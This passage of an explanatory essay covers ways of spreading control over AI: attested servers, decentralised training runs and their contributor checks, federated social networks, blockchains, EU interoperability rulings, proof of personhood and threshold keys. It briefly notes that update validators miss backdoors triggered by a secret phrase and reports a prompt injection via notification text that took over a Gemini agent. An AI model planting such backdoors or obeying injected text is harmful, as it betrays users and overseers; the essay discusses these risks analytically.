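Remote attestation can limit the operator's power to change a model secretly, but only if someone other than the operator decides which fingerprints are acceptable. Apple makes that decision for PCC, and its devices trust only software that Apple has approved. A hospital could decide for itself by renting sealed servers, running an open-weight model on them, and having its own computers check the attestations. It might build on OpenPCC, an open-source framework for private AI services (InfoQ, 2025).

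The company renting out the servers could then neither read the letters nor replace the model unnoticed, as long as the hardware's protections worked. It could still raise its price or end the contract, but the hospital could take the same model and the same list of fingerprints to a competitor. The hospital would have far fewer makers of sealed processors to choose from. A commenter quoted by InfoQ warns that these manufacturers hold the keys and could give others access, either willingly or because they were forced to.

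## Training models across many owners' machines

A hospital that runs an open-weight model, on its own machine or on a sealed server, still depends on whoever trained the model. Few organisations can train a leading model, partly because the usual method requires thousands of chips in one place. Decentralised training splits the work of training one model among independently owned machines that communicate over ordinary networks. If it worked well enough, universities, small companies and individuals could together train a model that none of them could afford to train alone.

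### Why training usually happens at one site

At each step of training, a language model predicts each next token in a batch of text, and software computes a gradient, a list that gives the direction and size of a useful change for every parameter. To speed up training, developers put copies of the model on many groups of chips and give each copy part of the batch. The groups average their gradients before changing their parameters. This keeps the copies identical, but no group can begin the next step until it receives the average.

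The gradient has one entry for every parameter. For 10 billion parameters at 2 bytes each it takes up 20 GB, and sending it over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes almost 27 minutes:

```
20 GB × 8 bits per byte  =  160,000 megabits
160,000 ÷ 100            =  1,600 seconds
```

A run of 100,000 steps would spend about five years just sending gradients. If the machines exchanged results only every 500 steps, the run's 200 exchanges would take less than four days. Larger models make the problem worse. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3 in the usual way over home connections would take 5,000 years.

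Data centres avoid this with links about a thousand times faster than a good home connection. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary training methods are also designed for identical chips that rarely fail. Even so, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. One failed chip can halt such a run, but a company that owns the cluster can swap in a spare and restart from a saved copy. Volunteers' machines differ in speed and can go offline without warning.

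### Exchanging results less often

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind, let each group of chips train alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges. They call each group a worker and the number of steps H:

```
repeat:
    each worker:
        local  = copy of the shared parameters
        train local for H steps on the worker's own data
        send change = shared − local
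    average = mean of all the workers' changes
    shared  = outer optimiser(shared, average)
```

Suppose one shared parameter is 1.00. After 500 steps, worker A has moved it to 0.90 and worker B to 0.80, so they send changes of 0.10 and 0.20. The simplest outer optimiser would subtract the average change, 0.15, to get 0.85, but this rule performed poorly in the experiments. DiLoCo's outer optimiser adds momentum, which carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, so a parameter that keeps moving in the same direction moves further each time.

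With eight workers and H set to 500, DiLoCo did slightly better than ordinary training that used the same amount of data and computing, and it communicated 500 times less. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 15.02 compared with 15.30. Quality fell slowly as exchanges became rarer, with perplexity 2.9% higher at an H of 1,000 than at 50. But the largest model in these experiments had 400 million parameters, far fewer than even the model on Buterin's laptop.

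Training also becomes less efficient as workers are added. Using results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that going from one worker to eight wastes about a third of the computing. If that pattern continued, 10,000 workers would need six times as much computing as a single site to get the same model, but nobody has tested this.

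Later methods also shrink each exchange. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used one called SparseLoCo. It divides the changes into blocks of 4,096, sends only the 64 largest in each block, and rounds each of those to two bits. It also sends 12 bits to identify each value's position:

```
ordinary exchange:  4,096 × 32 bits       =  131,072 bits
SparseLoCo:         64 × (2 + 12) bits    =      896 bits
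```

This is 146 times less data. Each worker records what it left out and adds 95% of it to its next set of changes, so a small change that recurs every round eventually reaches the others.

### The main runs

Prime Intellect, a start-up, used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1 on machines in several countries. Nous Research trained Consilience on its Psyche network, using a different method of compressing updates. Both companies chose who could take part, whereas Covenant AI and Pluralis Research let people join their runs without individual approval. The table's estimates of the computing used in each run assume six operations per parameter per token, a common rule of thumb.

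| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Contributors | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 approved machines at a time | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | 29 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70 | 48 × 10²² |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 machines | 3 × 10²² |

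Lidin and colleagues compared INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Covenant-72B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, and the version of Consilience they tested scored 24.2%. Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. The models learned from different data, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it is still good evidence that a network of separate owners can train a large, working model. Llama 2 came out in 2023, however, so on this test the best decentralised model was almost three years behind. The best open-weight models from ordinary companies are months behind the frontier.

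Contributors to Covenant-72B also could not use home computers, because each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. Lidin and colleagues report that the chips computed for 20 minutes at a time and then exchanged results for 70 seconds, over links limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads. The reported speed and exchange time are inconsistent. Even after compression, one contributor's changes total about 2 GB, so with 20 contributors each has to download 19 sets, or about 37 GB. That would take ten minutes at 500 megabits per second but 75 seconds at 500 mega*bytes* per second, so the links were probably eight times faster than the paper states.

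INTELLECT-2 distributed a later stage of training, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that score well. This stage suits scattered machines because they can produce attempts separately, using a slightly outdated copy of the model, while another group of machines updates the model. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines helped to train an existing 32-billion-parameter model in this way. It is doubtful that the training improved the model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though the cause might be a wider problem with this kind of training. Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

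### Giving each machine part of the model

In DiLoCo, every worker holds the whole model, which rules out most consumer graphics cards. Avraham and colleagues at Pluralis instead split their model into seven stages, each a few layers deep, and gave each machine one stage. A coordinating program sends a piece of text through one machine per stage, then sends the corrections back along the same route. The machines compress the data they pass between stages about a hundredfold. Machines that hold the same stage keep their copies similar by averaging 5% of their parameters every 20 steps.

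Most of the 330 machines had consumer graphics cards, and machines left the network 607 times during the 40-day run, about once every hour and a half. The network still achieved 63% of the efficiency of a centralised system with the same computing power. Larger models should suit this method better, because doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the computing inside each stage. Machines therefore spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data. The 8.6-billion-parameter run doesn't show whether that holds for a model a hundred times larger.

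BlockTrain, which the company Spheroid Labs published in June 2026, divides a model into blocks that can learn independently (Toth and Oprisa, 2026, *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*). Ordinary training passes the error at the end of the model back through every layer, so a machine with the early layers has to wait for all the others. In BlockTrain, each block receives some text and the correct continuation with random noise added to it, and learns to recover the original continuation. The amount of noise differs between blocks. To generate text, the finished model starts with pure noise and passes it through the blocks in order, from those trained with the most noise to those trained with the least.

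With too little noise, a block can recover the answer from its noisy input, so it does very well in training but fails when the input doesn't contain the answer. After Toth and Oprisa corrected for this, their model had a prediction error of 1.359, close to the figure of about 1.32 for a model trained in the usual way on the same text.

That model had only about 40 million parameters and three blocks. Toth and Oprisa report that each worker needed 500 times less memory for training records than the full model would. Splitting a model into three equal blocks should reduce this memory only about threefold, so the comparison must be with a much larger model than the one they trained. Their test over the internet used three machines and a central coordinator, and ended with an error of 1.811 after a shorter run. They also ran a version with 75.8 billion parameters to measure its speed, but they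 filled it with random numbers, so it could not write anything useful. In simulations, quality held up when 86% of updates arrived in time but fell sharply below about 60%, which is worrying for a network of volunteers. Toth and Oprisa leave security to a separate paper and don't claim that the gap in quality would stay small in larger models.

### How far the networks are from the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used about 1,000 times less computing than leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B is in the same range, and leading models have advanced since then.

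Decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. But by the estimates in the table, Covenant-72B, which was already training in late 2025, used less than twice as much computing as Consilience, so growth may have slowed.

Epoch AI also looks at how many machines such projects might attract. The largest volunteer project was Folding@home, in which people lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak, it had enough computing power to do about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly what it took to train GPT-4. Bitcoin's miners, who work for money, own equipment worth about $30 billion. The same sum spent on AI chips would have paid for a frontier-scale training run in 2025. Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth probably won't stop decentralised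 training from growing, but the networks are unlikely to gather enough chips to reach the frontier this decade.

A network can be useful without training frontier models. If every company stopped publishing open weights, a town council could still get a newer model from a project like Covenant-72B, though at present it would do better to keep using the last good model a company had released.

### Checking contributors nobody knows

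Some contributors to an open training run will have faulty machines. Others may send random numbers to collect a reward, copy somebody else's work, or try to damage the model. Early volunteer projects mostly avoided these problems. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes one that admitted only people on an approved list and assumed that all their calculations were correct.

Covenant AI used a system called Gauntlet, in which a program called a validator tests the updates that contributors send. The validator measures how well the model predicts a small sample of text before and after applying one contributor's update, and gives the update a higher score if the predictions improve. It can't test every contributor in every round, so it keeps a running ranking of them, similar to chess ratings.

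Gauntlet also assigns each contributor its own data. If a contributor copies an update from a rival who trained on different text, the copy will probably help no more with the copier's assigned text than with other text. A contributor whose update helps more with other text gets a negative score. Gauntlet scales each update by the typical update size in that round, so if nineteen contributors send updates of size 1 and another sends one of size 100, the large one doesn't outweigh the rest.

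On average, about 24 contributors were active in each round, and the validator used updates from about 17 of them. Covenant AI capped the number used at 20, so some of the updates left out may have been good. The quality of the finished model suggests that these checks stop freeloaders and crude sabotage. They offer much less protection against a hidden behaviour triggered only by a secret phrase, because an update could add such a behaviour and still improve the model's predictions on ordinary text.

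Pluralis relied more on controlling what contributors could do. Its Authorizer program checked the software on each machine before admitting it. New machines received averaged parameters for 400 steps, then ran on a trial basis for another 100 before their own parameters were included in the averages. Only Pluralis's machines calculated the averages, so a contributor that left halfway through couldn't spoil the result for everyone else.

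### Who decides what the network trains

These checks work because one party runs them, which gives that party a point of control over the whole run. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that their run "was not decentralized". Pluralis admitted contributors, calculated the averages, ran the first and last stages of the model, and stored its saved copies. Avraham and colleagues also write that no single party ever possesses the full weights. That may be true of the contributors, but a company with the saved copies of every stage could presumably assemble the full model.

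Covenant AI coordinated its run through a blockchain called Bittensor, which let anyone with suitable machines join. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Counterweights and Complementarities* that a blockchain does not guarantee decentralisation, which depends on how people design and govern the system. Covenant AI's developers chose the model's design and training text, and changed the training schedule when fewer contributors than expected took part. The validator decided whose work counted. All updates passed through storage run by one company, Cloudflare, which could have interrupted the run by closing the accounts.

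Contributors could leave, which gave them some influence, but they had no vote on what the model learned. A hospital that wanted more medical text in the training data would have had to persuade Covenant AI or start its own run. Kryś and colleagues describe a more ambitious design in which machines coordinate directly and verify each other's work with cryptographic proofs. In July 2025 they found that no project had fully achieved this.

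Training a model across many owners' machines doesn't determine who controls the finished model. Covenant AI published its model's weights, so anyone can run the model without its permission. Pluralis hopes eventually to make its model's weights impossible to extract from the network, so that the people who contributed machines can earn money from the model. This might lead more people to contribute machines, but a hospital could then use the model only through the network, and would lose the privacy and independence of running it locally.

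### What large companies gain

Large companies can use these methods to link their own data centres. The machines are then spread across several sites, but one owner still controls them, so Kryś and colleagues call this distributed rather than decentralised training. They note that OpenAI had already trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google had done the same with Gemini 1.5.

Electricity is the main reason to spread training across sites. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains that supplying five gigawatts in one place in the United States is hard, and that spreading the demand over several counties or states is easier. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a ten-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although Epoch AI expects companies to build larger single sites first.

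Google, which invented DiLoCo, is still developing it. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that copes better with failures. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that this version trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions with 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary training, and matched the quality of training in a single data centre. The links between regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, at least twenty times as much as the home connection in the earlier calculation.

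A serious objection to decentralised training as a way of dispersing power is that a company with a million chips can adopt any improvement that volunteers make and combine it with faster links and machines it fully controls. Small owners still benefit more in one respect, because without DiLoCo Google could train large models, but a group of universities with ordinary connections could hardly train one together. So the methods probably let more people train medium-sized models without reducing the largest companies' lead.

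### Governing a run with no single owner

Governments can oversee frontier training relatively easily because it takes place in a few large data centres, whose owners they can identify and instruct. A run spread across many owners' machines in several countries is harder to detect, and there may be nobody who is accountable for it or able to stop it. Kryś and colleagues report that developers of decentralised AI recognise this "no off-switch" problem but have no clear solution. Such runs would also weaken any agreed limit on computing, which works only if somebody can tell how much each run uses.

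If no single party can shut down a training run, a government can't stop it to silence critics, but that protection also keeps the government from stopping the run when the model turns out to be dangerous.

Kryś and colleagues suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and society has time to develop defences. The decentralised models trained so far used a thousandth of the computing of frontier models, and they are less worrying than the stronger open-weight models that companies already publish. These runs also had identifiable organisers whom a regulator could have contacted, and Covenant AI and Pluralis could both have stopped theirs. That would change if the developers succeeded in removing the central coordinator, as they aim to. Governments would then have to rely more on controlling the supply of advanced chips, which decentralised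 training needs as much as any other kind of training.

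## Networks and data stores without a single operator

A person who runs an AI model at home still needs other people's services to send a message or book a taxi. The platforms that provide these services usually control the user's account, the data in it, and other software's access to it. AI makes this control more valuable. A platform can use a model to analyse years of messages if it holds them in readable form, and it can decide which AI agents may connect. Meta let people use ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants inside WhatsApp until January 2026, then banned them and left only Meta AI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition, orders WhatsApp access restored*.

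People who dislike such a decision can leave, but they can't take their contacts with them. Suppose a nurse named Ana posts health advice to 3,000 followers and wants to change providers. On a conventional platform she can usually download her posts, but she has to find her followers again, and the company can close her account before she does. Three other designs would make her move easier.

### Moving between federated servers

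In a federated network, servers with different owners exchange messages, as email providers do. Many of these networks use ActivityPub, a standard from 2018. The best known is Mastodon, which consists of thousands of independent servers, as *Decentralized Social Media and Artificial Intelligence in Digital Public Health Monitoring* (2025) describes. Ana's server keeps her account and sends each new post to her followers' servers. In simplified form, the message is:

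```
type:    Create
actor:   ana@old.example
object:  "The clinic is closed on Friday"
to:      ana's followers
```

To move to another Mastodon server, a user opens an account there and lists the old account as an alias of the new one. The old server then sends a "Move" message to the followers' servers, which check that the new account lists the old one and switch the followers to the new account. The user can download their old posts, but Mastodon doesn't add them to the new account.

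Ana's old server has to send the Move message, so she loses her followers if its administrator has already deleted her account or the server has shut down without warning. Administrators of other servers can also refuse all messages from her new one. ActivityPub itself doesn't encrypt private messages, so administrators can read any that pass through their servers.

### Accounts that can move without permission

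The social network Bluesky developed the AT Protocol to overcome Mastodon's tendency to centralise, according to *The Dawn of Decentralized Social Media* (2024). *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) describes how the protocol divides a platform into separate components. One server stores a user's posts, while other services collect posts from the whole network, build timelines and label harmful material. Users can switch to a different labelling service without moving their posts to another server.

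Her account has a permanent identifier that doesn't include the name of her server. A public directory links the two:

```
identifier:                ana-7f3k
server:                    old.example
keys that may change this: Ana's key, old server's key
```

To move, Ana copies her posts to a new server and signs a change to the second line. Her followers don't have to do anything, because they follow the identifier. Her posts carry digital signatures, so the new server can check that nobody has altered them, even if they come from Ana's own backup.

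If Ana has a key and a recent backup, her old server's operator can't stop her from leaving. But the server normally manages its users' keys, so anyone who hasn't arranged both in advance still needs the operator's cooperation. The directory's operator can't move Ana's account without a key, but could refuse to record her change. The company behind the main app can also hide her posts from the app's users, wherever she stores them. Bluesky keeps private messages outside this portable store, so Ana would leave those behind.

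Anyone, including AI companies, can easily collect public posts from both networks. *Decentralized Social Media and Artificial Intelligence in Digital Public Health Monitoring* mentions an analysis that used language models to search more than 90 million Mastodon posts for public-health signals. An open network prevents any one company from having exclusive access to this data, but it doesn't protect the people who post from surveillance.

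### Keeping the main copy on the user's device

Local-first software keeps the main copy of the data on the user's device and uses servers only to pass changes between devices. The research lab Ink & Switch popularised the term in 2019. The approach suits documents and shared lists better than a public feed, which needs somebody to collect posts from strangers.

Suppose Ana and her colleague Ben share a list of supplies, and both edit it without an internet connection. The software gives every item a unique label, made from the device's name and a counter, and records each deletion by label:

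```
both start with:   A1 bandages, A2 gloves
Ana offline:       adds A3 masks
Ben offline:       deletes A2, adds B1 syringes
after syncing:     A1 bandages, A3 masks, B1 syringes
```

Both devices end up with the same list, whichever change arrives first. Programmers call a data structure with this property a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT). If Ana and Ben both rename the bandages, the software still needs a rule for choosing a name, or it has to show both names.

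Ana can switch the company that passes on her changes in the app's settings. If the devices encrypt the changes, neither company can read them. But Ana is responsible for her own backups, and she can't make Ben delete his copy if he leaves the clinic. The app's developer also keeps some power, because an update could change the file format or remove the choice of company.

| Design | What moves | What Ana can lose | Who can block the move |
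|---|---|---|---|
| ActivityPub, as in Mastodon | Followers | Old posts in her new account | The old server |
| AT Protocol, as in Bluesky | Posts, identity and followers | Private messages | The directory, or the old server if only it has the keys |
| Local-first software | Everything on the device | Data she hasn't backed up | The app's developer, through an update |

### Shared records with no trusted keeper

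Merging changes doesn't work when only one of them can be valid. If Ana and Ben both book the last free room while offline, their devices can merge the bookings, but that doesn't settle who gets the room. Digital money has the same problem, because someone could spend the same coin twice. A bank prevents this by keeping the official record. A blockchain instead lets many computers agree on the order of entries without one party keeping the record.

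In Bitcoin, computers called miners collect transactions into a block, add the fingerprint of the previous block, and search for a number that gives the new block a fingerprint below a set limit. They can find it only by trial and error, so a miner with 10% of the computing power produces about 10% of the blocks. If two versions of the ledger exist, everyone follows the one that took the most computation to produce.

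An attacker who wants to reverse a payment has to build a rival version that starts before it and overtakes the original. If the attacker has a share *q* of the computing power and is *z* blocks behind, the chance of ever catching up is:

```
(q / (1 − q))^z    if q is less than half
1                  otherwise
```

An attacker five blocks behind has about a 1 in 59,000 chance of catching up with 10% of the computing power, and a 1.4% chance with 30%. An attacker with more than half will eventually succeed. The real risk is higher because attackers can start secretly before the recipient accepts the payment. David Rosenthal, a retired software engineer, explains in *The Gaslit Asset Class* (2025) that making a payment 99.9% safe takes about an hour if nobody has more than 10% of the power, but four hours if somebody has 30%.

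A miner with a majority of the network's computing power could reverse its own payments and keep other people's payments out of the ledger. It couldn't spend their coins, because that requires their private keys.

A blockchain could also hold Ana's entry in the AT Protocol's directory, so no single operator could refuse to record her move. But Bitcoin can handle only about seven transactions per second. At that rate, recording one move each for a hundred million people would take about 165 days, even if nobody used Bitcoin for anything else. Other blockchains are faster, but on most of them, someone who loses a private key has nobody to ask for help.

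A ledger also can't detect events outside it. If Ana buys a stethoscope, the ledger can hold her payment until the stethoscope arrives, but somebody has to report the delivery. Rosenthal cites a 2021 proof by Amir Kafshdar Goharshady that, if both sides act in their own interest, no automated contract can settle such a sale without either relying on a third party or letting one side extort the other.

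### How control becomes concentrated again

All these networks let new operators join, but a few operators often end up with most of the users. *A Herd of Young Mastodonts* (2024) cites an earlier study in which 5% of Mastodon's servers hosted 90% of its users and 94% of their posts. *The Activist's Guide to the Decentralized Social Universe* (2026) explains that large servers attract people because popular posts and many other users are already there. Administrators favour a few cheap, easy-to-use hosting companies, so servers with different administrators can depend on the same company to stay online. On Bluesky, storing one person's posts takes little equipment, but collecting everyone's takes far more. Bluesky's own company has hosted most accounts.

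Bitcoin's concentration matters more, because whoever controls a majority of the computing power can rewrite the ledger. Rosenthal reports that a single pool, GHash, controlled 51% of mining on 13 June 2014. In March 2021, a group of pools accounted for 86%, and all but one of them had known links to Bitmain, the largest maker of mining chips. On Ethereum, validators deposit currency instead of competing with computing power, and one service, Lido, controls 24% of the deposits. ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies* reports that Buterin considers Lido no threat, because its token holders govern it jointly and many independent operators run its machines. Lido also holds less than the one-third share that could stop Ethereum from finalising new blocks. But its operators still depend on the token holders' decisions.

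Rosenthal blames economies of scale for the concentration of Bitcoin mining. Large mining companies get cheaper electricity and earlier access to new chips, which raises their profits and lets them expand further. He draws on the economist W. Brian Arthur's work on increasing returns, in which an early lead makes the next gain easier. Bitcoin's inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, expected this outcome, writing three days after publishing the design that running the network would be left increasingly to "specialists with server farms".

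Small miners also have a reason to join pools even if their costs are as low as anyone's. Rosenthal estimates that about 15 million machines mine Bitcoin and that each stays profitable for about 18 months. The network produces a block every ten minutes, or roughly 79,000 in 18 months, so only about one machine in 190 would ever earn a reward by mining alone. A pool gives small miners a small but steady income instead, but the pool's operator chooses which transactions go into its blocks.

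Rosenthal owns shares in Nvidia and says he has no stake in cryptocurrencies. He also helped build LOCKSS, a system in which many libraries keep copies of the same journals, so he is not hostile to decentralisation in general. His evidence is strong for Bitcoin. Social networks have different economies of scale, but running a server for 10,000 people still takes less than a hundred times the work of running one for 100, and most people don't want to run one at all.

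One reply is that a large operator has less power if its users can leave easily. When the Bitcoin mining pool GHash passed 51% of the network's computing power, miners moved to other pools, which they could do in minutes because they owned their machines. GHash then promised to stay below 40%. Similarly, Mastodon users can keep their followers when they move to another server, so an administrator who starts charging high fees can lose users who would have stayed on a closed platform. Only some users need to be willing to leave, because the administrator usually doesn't know which ones they are and has to treat everyone well.

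This reply is convincing when leaving is easy and the alternatives are independent. A miner who left one large pool in 2021 might have joined another with links to Bitmain. Attackers can also benefit when leaving is easy. Rosenthal describes how a company called Qubic paid miners to join its pool in 2025 to try to gain a majority on Monero, a smaller cryptocurrency. AI could also weaken the threat to leave, since an operator could use a model to predict which users are likely to go and give only them a better deal.

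### Access required by law

Interoperability, the ability of separate products to work together, can reduce a platform's power over people who never leave it. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires interoperability of the largest platforms. In July 2026 the European Commission applied the requirement to AI assistants on Google's Android, which 60% of Europeans with a mobile phone use, according to its *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

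The EU's decision on Android covers 11 features. The Hacker News' *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen* (2026) reports that six of them, including continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen, must be open to any app that has the user's consent. Google may require certification for the other five, which include controlling other apps, but users can waive that requirement for a particular assistant. Most of the changes are due by August 2027.

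Bruegel (2026), an economic think tank, supports acting before one company dominates AI services. It notes that European and American authorities spent more than a decade trying to undo Google's dominance in search, largely without success.

Google objects that the decision gives outside apps powerful permissions and removes the checks that phone makers now carry out. The risk is real, but keeping rivals out wouldn't make Android safe. The Hacker News reports that researchers at SafeBreach used prompt injection in the text of a notification to take control of an agent in Google's own Gemini. Still, letting several assistants read notifications gives attackers more targets. The decision also doesn't reduce Gemini's access, so it helps competition more than privacy.

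Certification is meant to limit this risk, but it lets Google write the terms, which the Commission can review, and approve the organisations that certify its rivals. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) objects that the five restricted features are among those a rival assistant needs most. It adds that requirements such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" are hard to test objectively. In an earlier decision on Apple, the Commission ruled that a platform can't choose who benefits from interoperability.

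A second decision requires Google to share anonymised search records with rival search engines, including AI chatbots that search the web, from January 2027. Google must withhold any record whose query contains rare terms, such as a full name or a street address. It must also remove usernames and other direct identifiers from the remaining records and generalise their details so that at least 1,000 users share the same location, device type and language, up from 50 in the draft. Larger groups protect users better but give rivals less information about what those users wanted. Google still considers the method inadequate and has appealed against both decisions, as Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing* reports. It has also asked the court for interim relief, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026).

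A company can also respond by withholding a feature. Apple has not launched Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU, where it would have to offer comparable access to other assistants. It cites privacy and security, and asked for an 18-month transition. The Commission refused the request and says Apple alone decided to withhold the feature. Fakti.bg's *Apple vs. EU* reports no date for an agreement.

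The Commission used ordinary competition law in the WhatsApp case. Meta had banned rival assistants, then offered to readmit them for a fee that the Commission considered too high for them to sustain. In June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access until its investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. Meta replied that OpenAI could now use for free a product that European businesses pay for, according to the Associated Press' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026). MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission, in its full decision, also rejected Meta's argument that technical pressures justified the ban. The order gives WhatsApp's users a choice of assistant, but Meta still runs the network and their accounts.

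### Access without the platform's consent

Developers can also build products that work with a platform without its permission. Buterin calls this adversarial interoperability and includes it in his wider case for spreading technology. ForkLog's examples are a browser extension that filters AI spam out of X and an alternative app that shows a social network's posts in an order the user chooses. The platform keeps the data but loses some control over what its users see.

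Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose AI agent can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued, and in March 2026 a US judge temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's site. In August an appeals court lifted the ban because, under the law, Perplexity's users, not Perplexity, were probably accessing Amazon's computers, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. The court also said the ban would "impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). It left its ruling in place in September.

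The lawsuit continues, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a platform must accept its users' agents. Amazon can still try to detect and block them. It accuses Perplexity of disguising its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. A shopper who uses Comet also gives Perplexity's software access to an account that previously only Amazon could see.

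### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Open networks let almost anyone create an account, which makes them vulnerable to AI-run accounts. If somebody ran 100,000 accounts that each wrote ten fifty-token posts a day, writing the posts would cost $5 a day at the earlier assumed price of ten US cents per million tokens. A large platform can look for suspicious patterns across its whole network, but a volunteer with one server sees only part of it. Spam can therefore push people back to large platforms.

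Proof of personhood tries to limit each person to one account, or a few, without revealing who they are. An issuer first checks that Ana is a real person who hasn't enrolled before. Her phone creates a secret number, and the issuer adds a fingerprint of that number to a public list. When she joins a forum, her phone computes:

```
pseudonym = fingerprint(Ana's secret + forum's name)
```

The phone sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof that the same secret matches an entry on the list, without revealing which one. If Ana tries to open a second account on the forum, she gets the same pseudonym, so the forum can refuse. Another site receives a different pseudonym, so the two sites can't use the pseudonyms to link her accounts. The issuer can't link them either, because it doesn't know her secret.

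The hardest step is checking that nobody enrols twice. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, does this by scanning people's irises. Other issuers could rely on passports, or on existing members who vouch for new ones. None of these checks proves that a human writes the posts, because Ana could rent her pseudonym to someone who runs an AI agent. But running 100,000 accounts would require 100,000 willing people, and paying them would cost far more than $5 a day.

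If many sites required the same proof, its issuer would control access to all of them. An issuer that refused to enrol Ana would shut her out of every site at once, which is worse than a ban from one platform. An issuer could also enrol people who don't exist. For example, a government that issued the proofs could add 100,000 fictional citizens to the list and use them to sway an online vote, and the sites' privacy protections would make the fraud hard to find. Iris scans are a further danger if the issuer keeps them, because people can't change their eyes after a leak.

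Sites could reduce the issuer's power by accepting proofs from several independent issuers. With five issuers, Ana could still join if one refused her, but she could also open five accounts. That may be acceptable on a discussion forum, but in an online vote it would give her five votes, and one dishonest issuer could still add fictional voters.

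## Splitting control of compute, models and monitoring

A website can reduce an issuer's power by accepting proofs from other issuers. A data centre with 100,000 AI chips is harder to spread out, and the unrestricted version of a company's best model is unsafe to share widely. When a powerful resource has to stay in a few hands, the right to use it can still be divided so that no one can use it alone.

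### Threshold schemes

Under a threshold scheme, an action needs the consent of at least *k* of *n* key holders. In the simplest kind, each holder has a private signing key, and a machine executes an order only if the order has valid signatures from at least *k* holders.

Another kind splits a single key into pieces, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose a hospital wants any two of its three directors to be able to unlock an archive, and the key to the archive is the number 7. It takes a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each director one point on the line:

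```
director 1:   x = 1, y = 10
director 2:   x = 2, y = 13
director 3:   x = 3, y = 16
```

Two directors can draw the line through their points and read off the 7, but one director can't, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Real schemes use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that one point reveals nothing. To require three people instead of two, a scheme can use a curve that takes three points to determine.

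How much protection does this give? As an illustration, suppose five people hold keys, each has a 10% chance of being corrupt, and their chances are independent. Under a 3-of-5 rule, abuse takes at least three corrupt holders:

```
exactly three:   10 × 0.1³ × 0.9²  =  0.00810
exactly four:     5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9   =  0.00045
all five:              0.1⁵        =  0.00001
total                                 0.00856
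```

The 10 in the top line is the number of ways to choose three people out of five. The total is about 0.0086, or one in 117, compared with one in ten if a single person held the key.

Key holders can also do harm by refusing to sign an order that everyone needs. If each also has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the choice of *k* has these effects:

| Signatures needed | Chance of abuse | Chance of wrongful blocking |
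|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Raising *k*, the number of signatures required, makes abuse harder but blocking easier, so the right number depends on whether a wrongful approval or a wrongful block would be worse. A weapon launch might require all five signatures, while one or two may be enough to shut down a faulty machine.

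These figures hold only if the five key holders are independent. Suppose that three of them owe their jobs to the same minister and sign whatever she tells them to. If she has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance of abuse is back to 10%, and the other two make no difference. A flaw in a device that all five use to store their keys could have the same effect, even if the key holders have never met.

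### A weekly signature for AI chips

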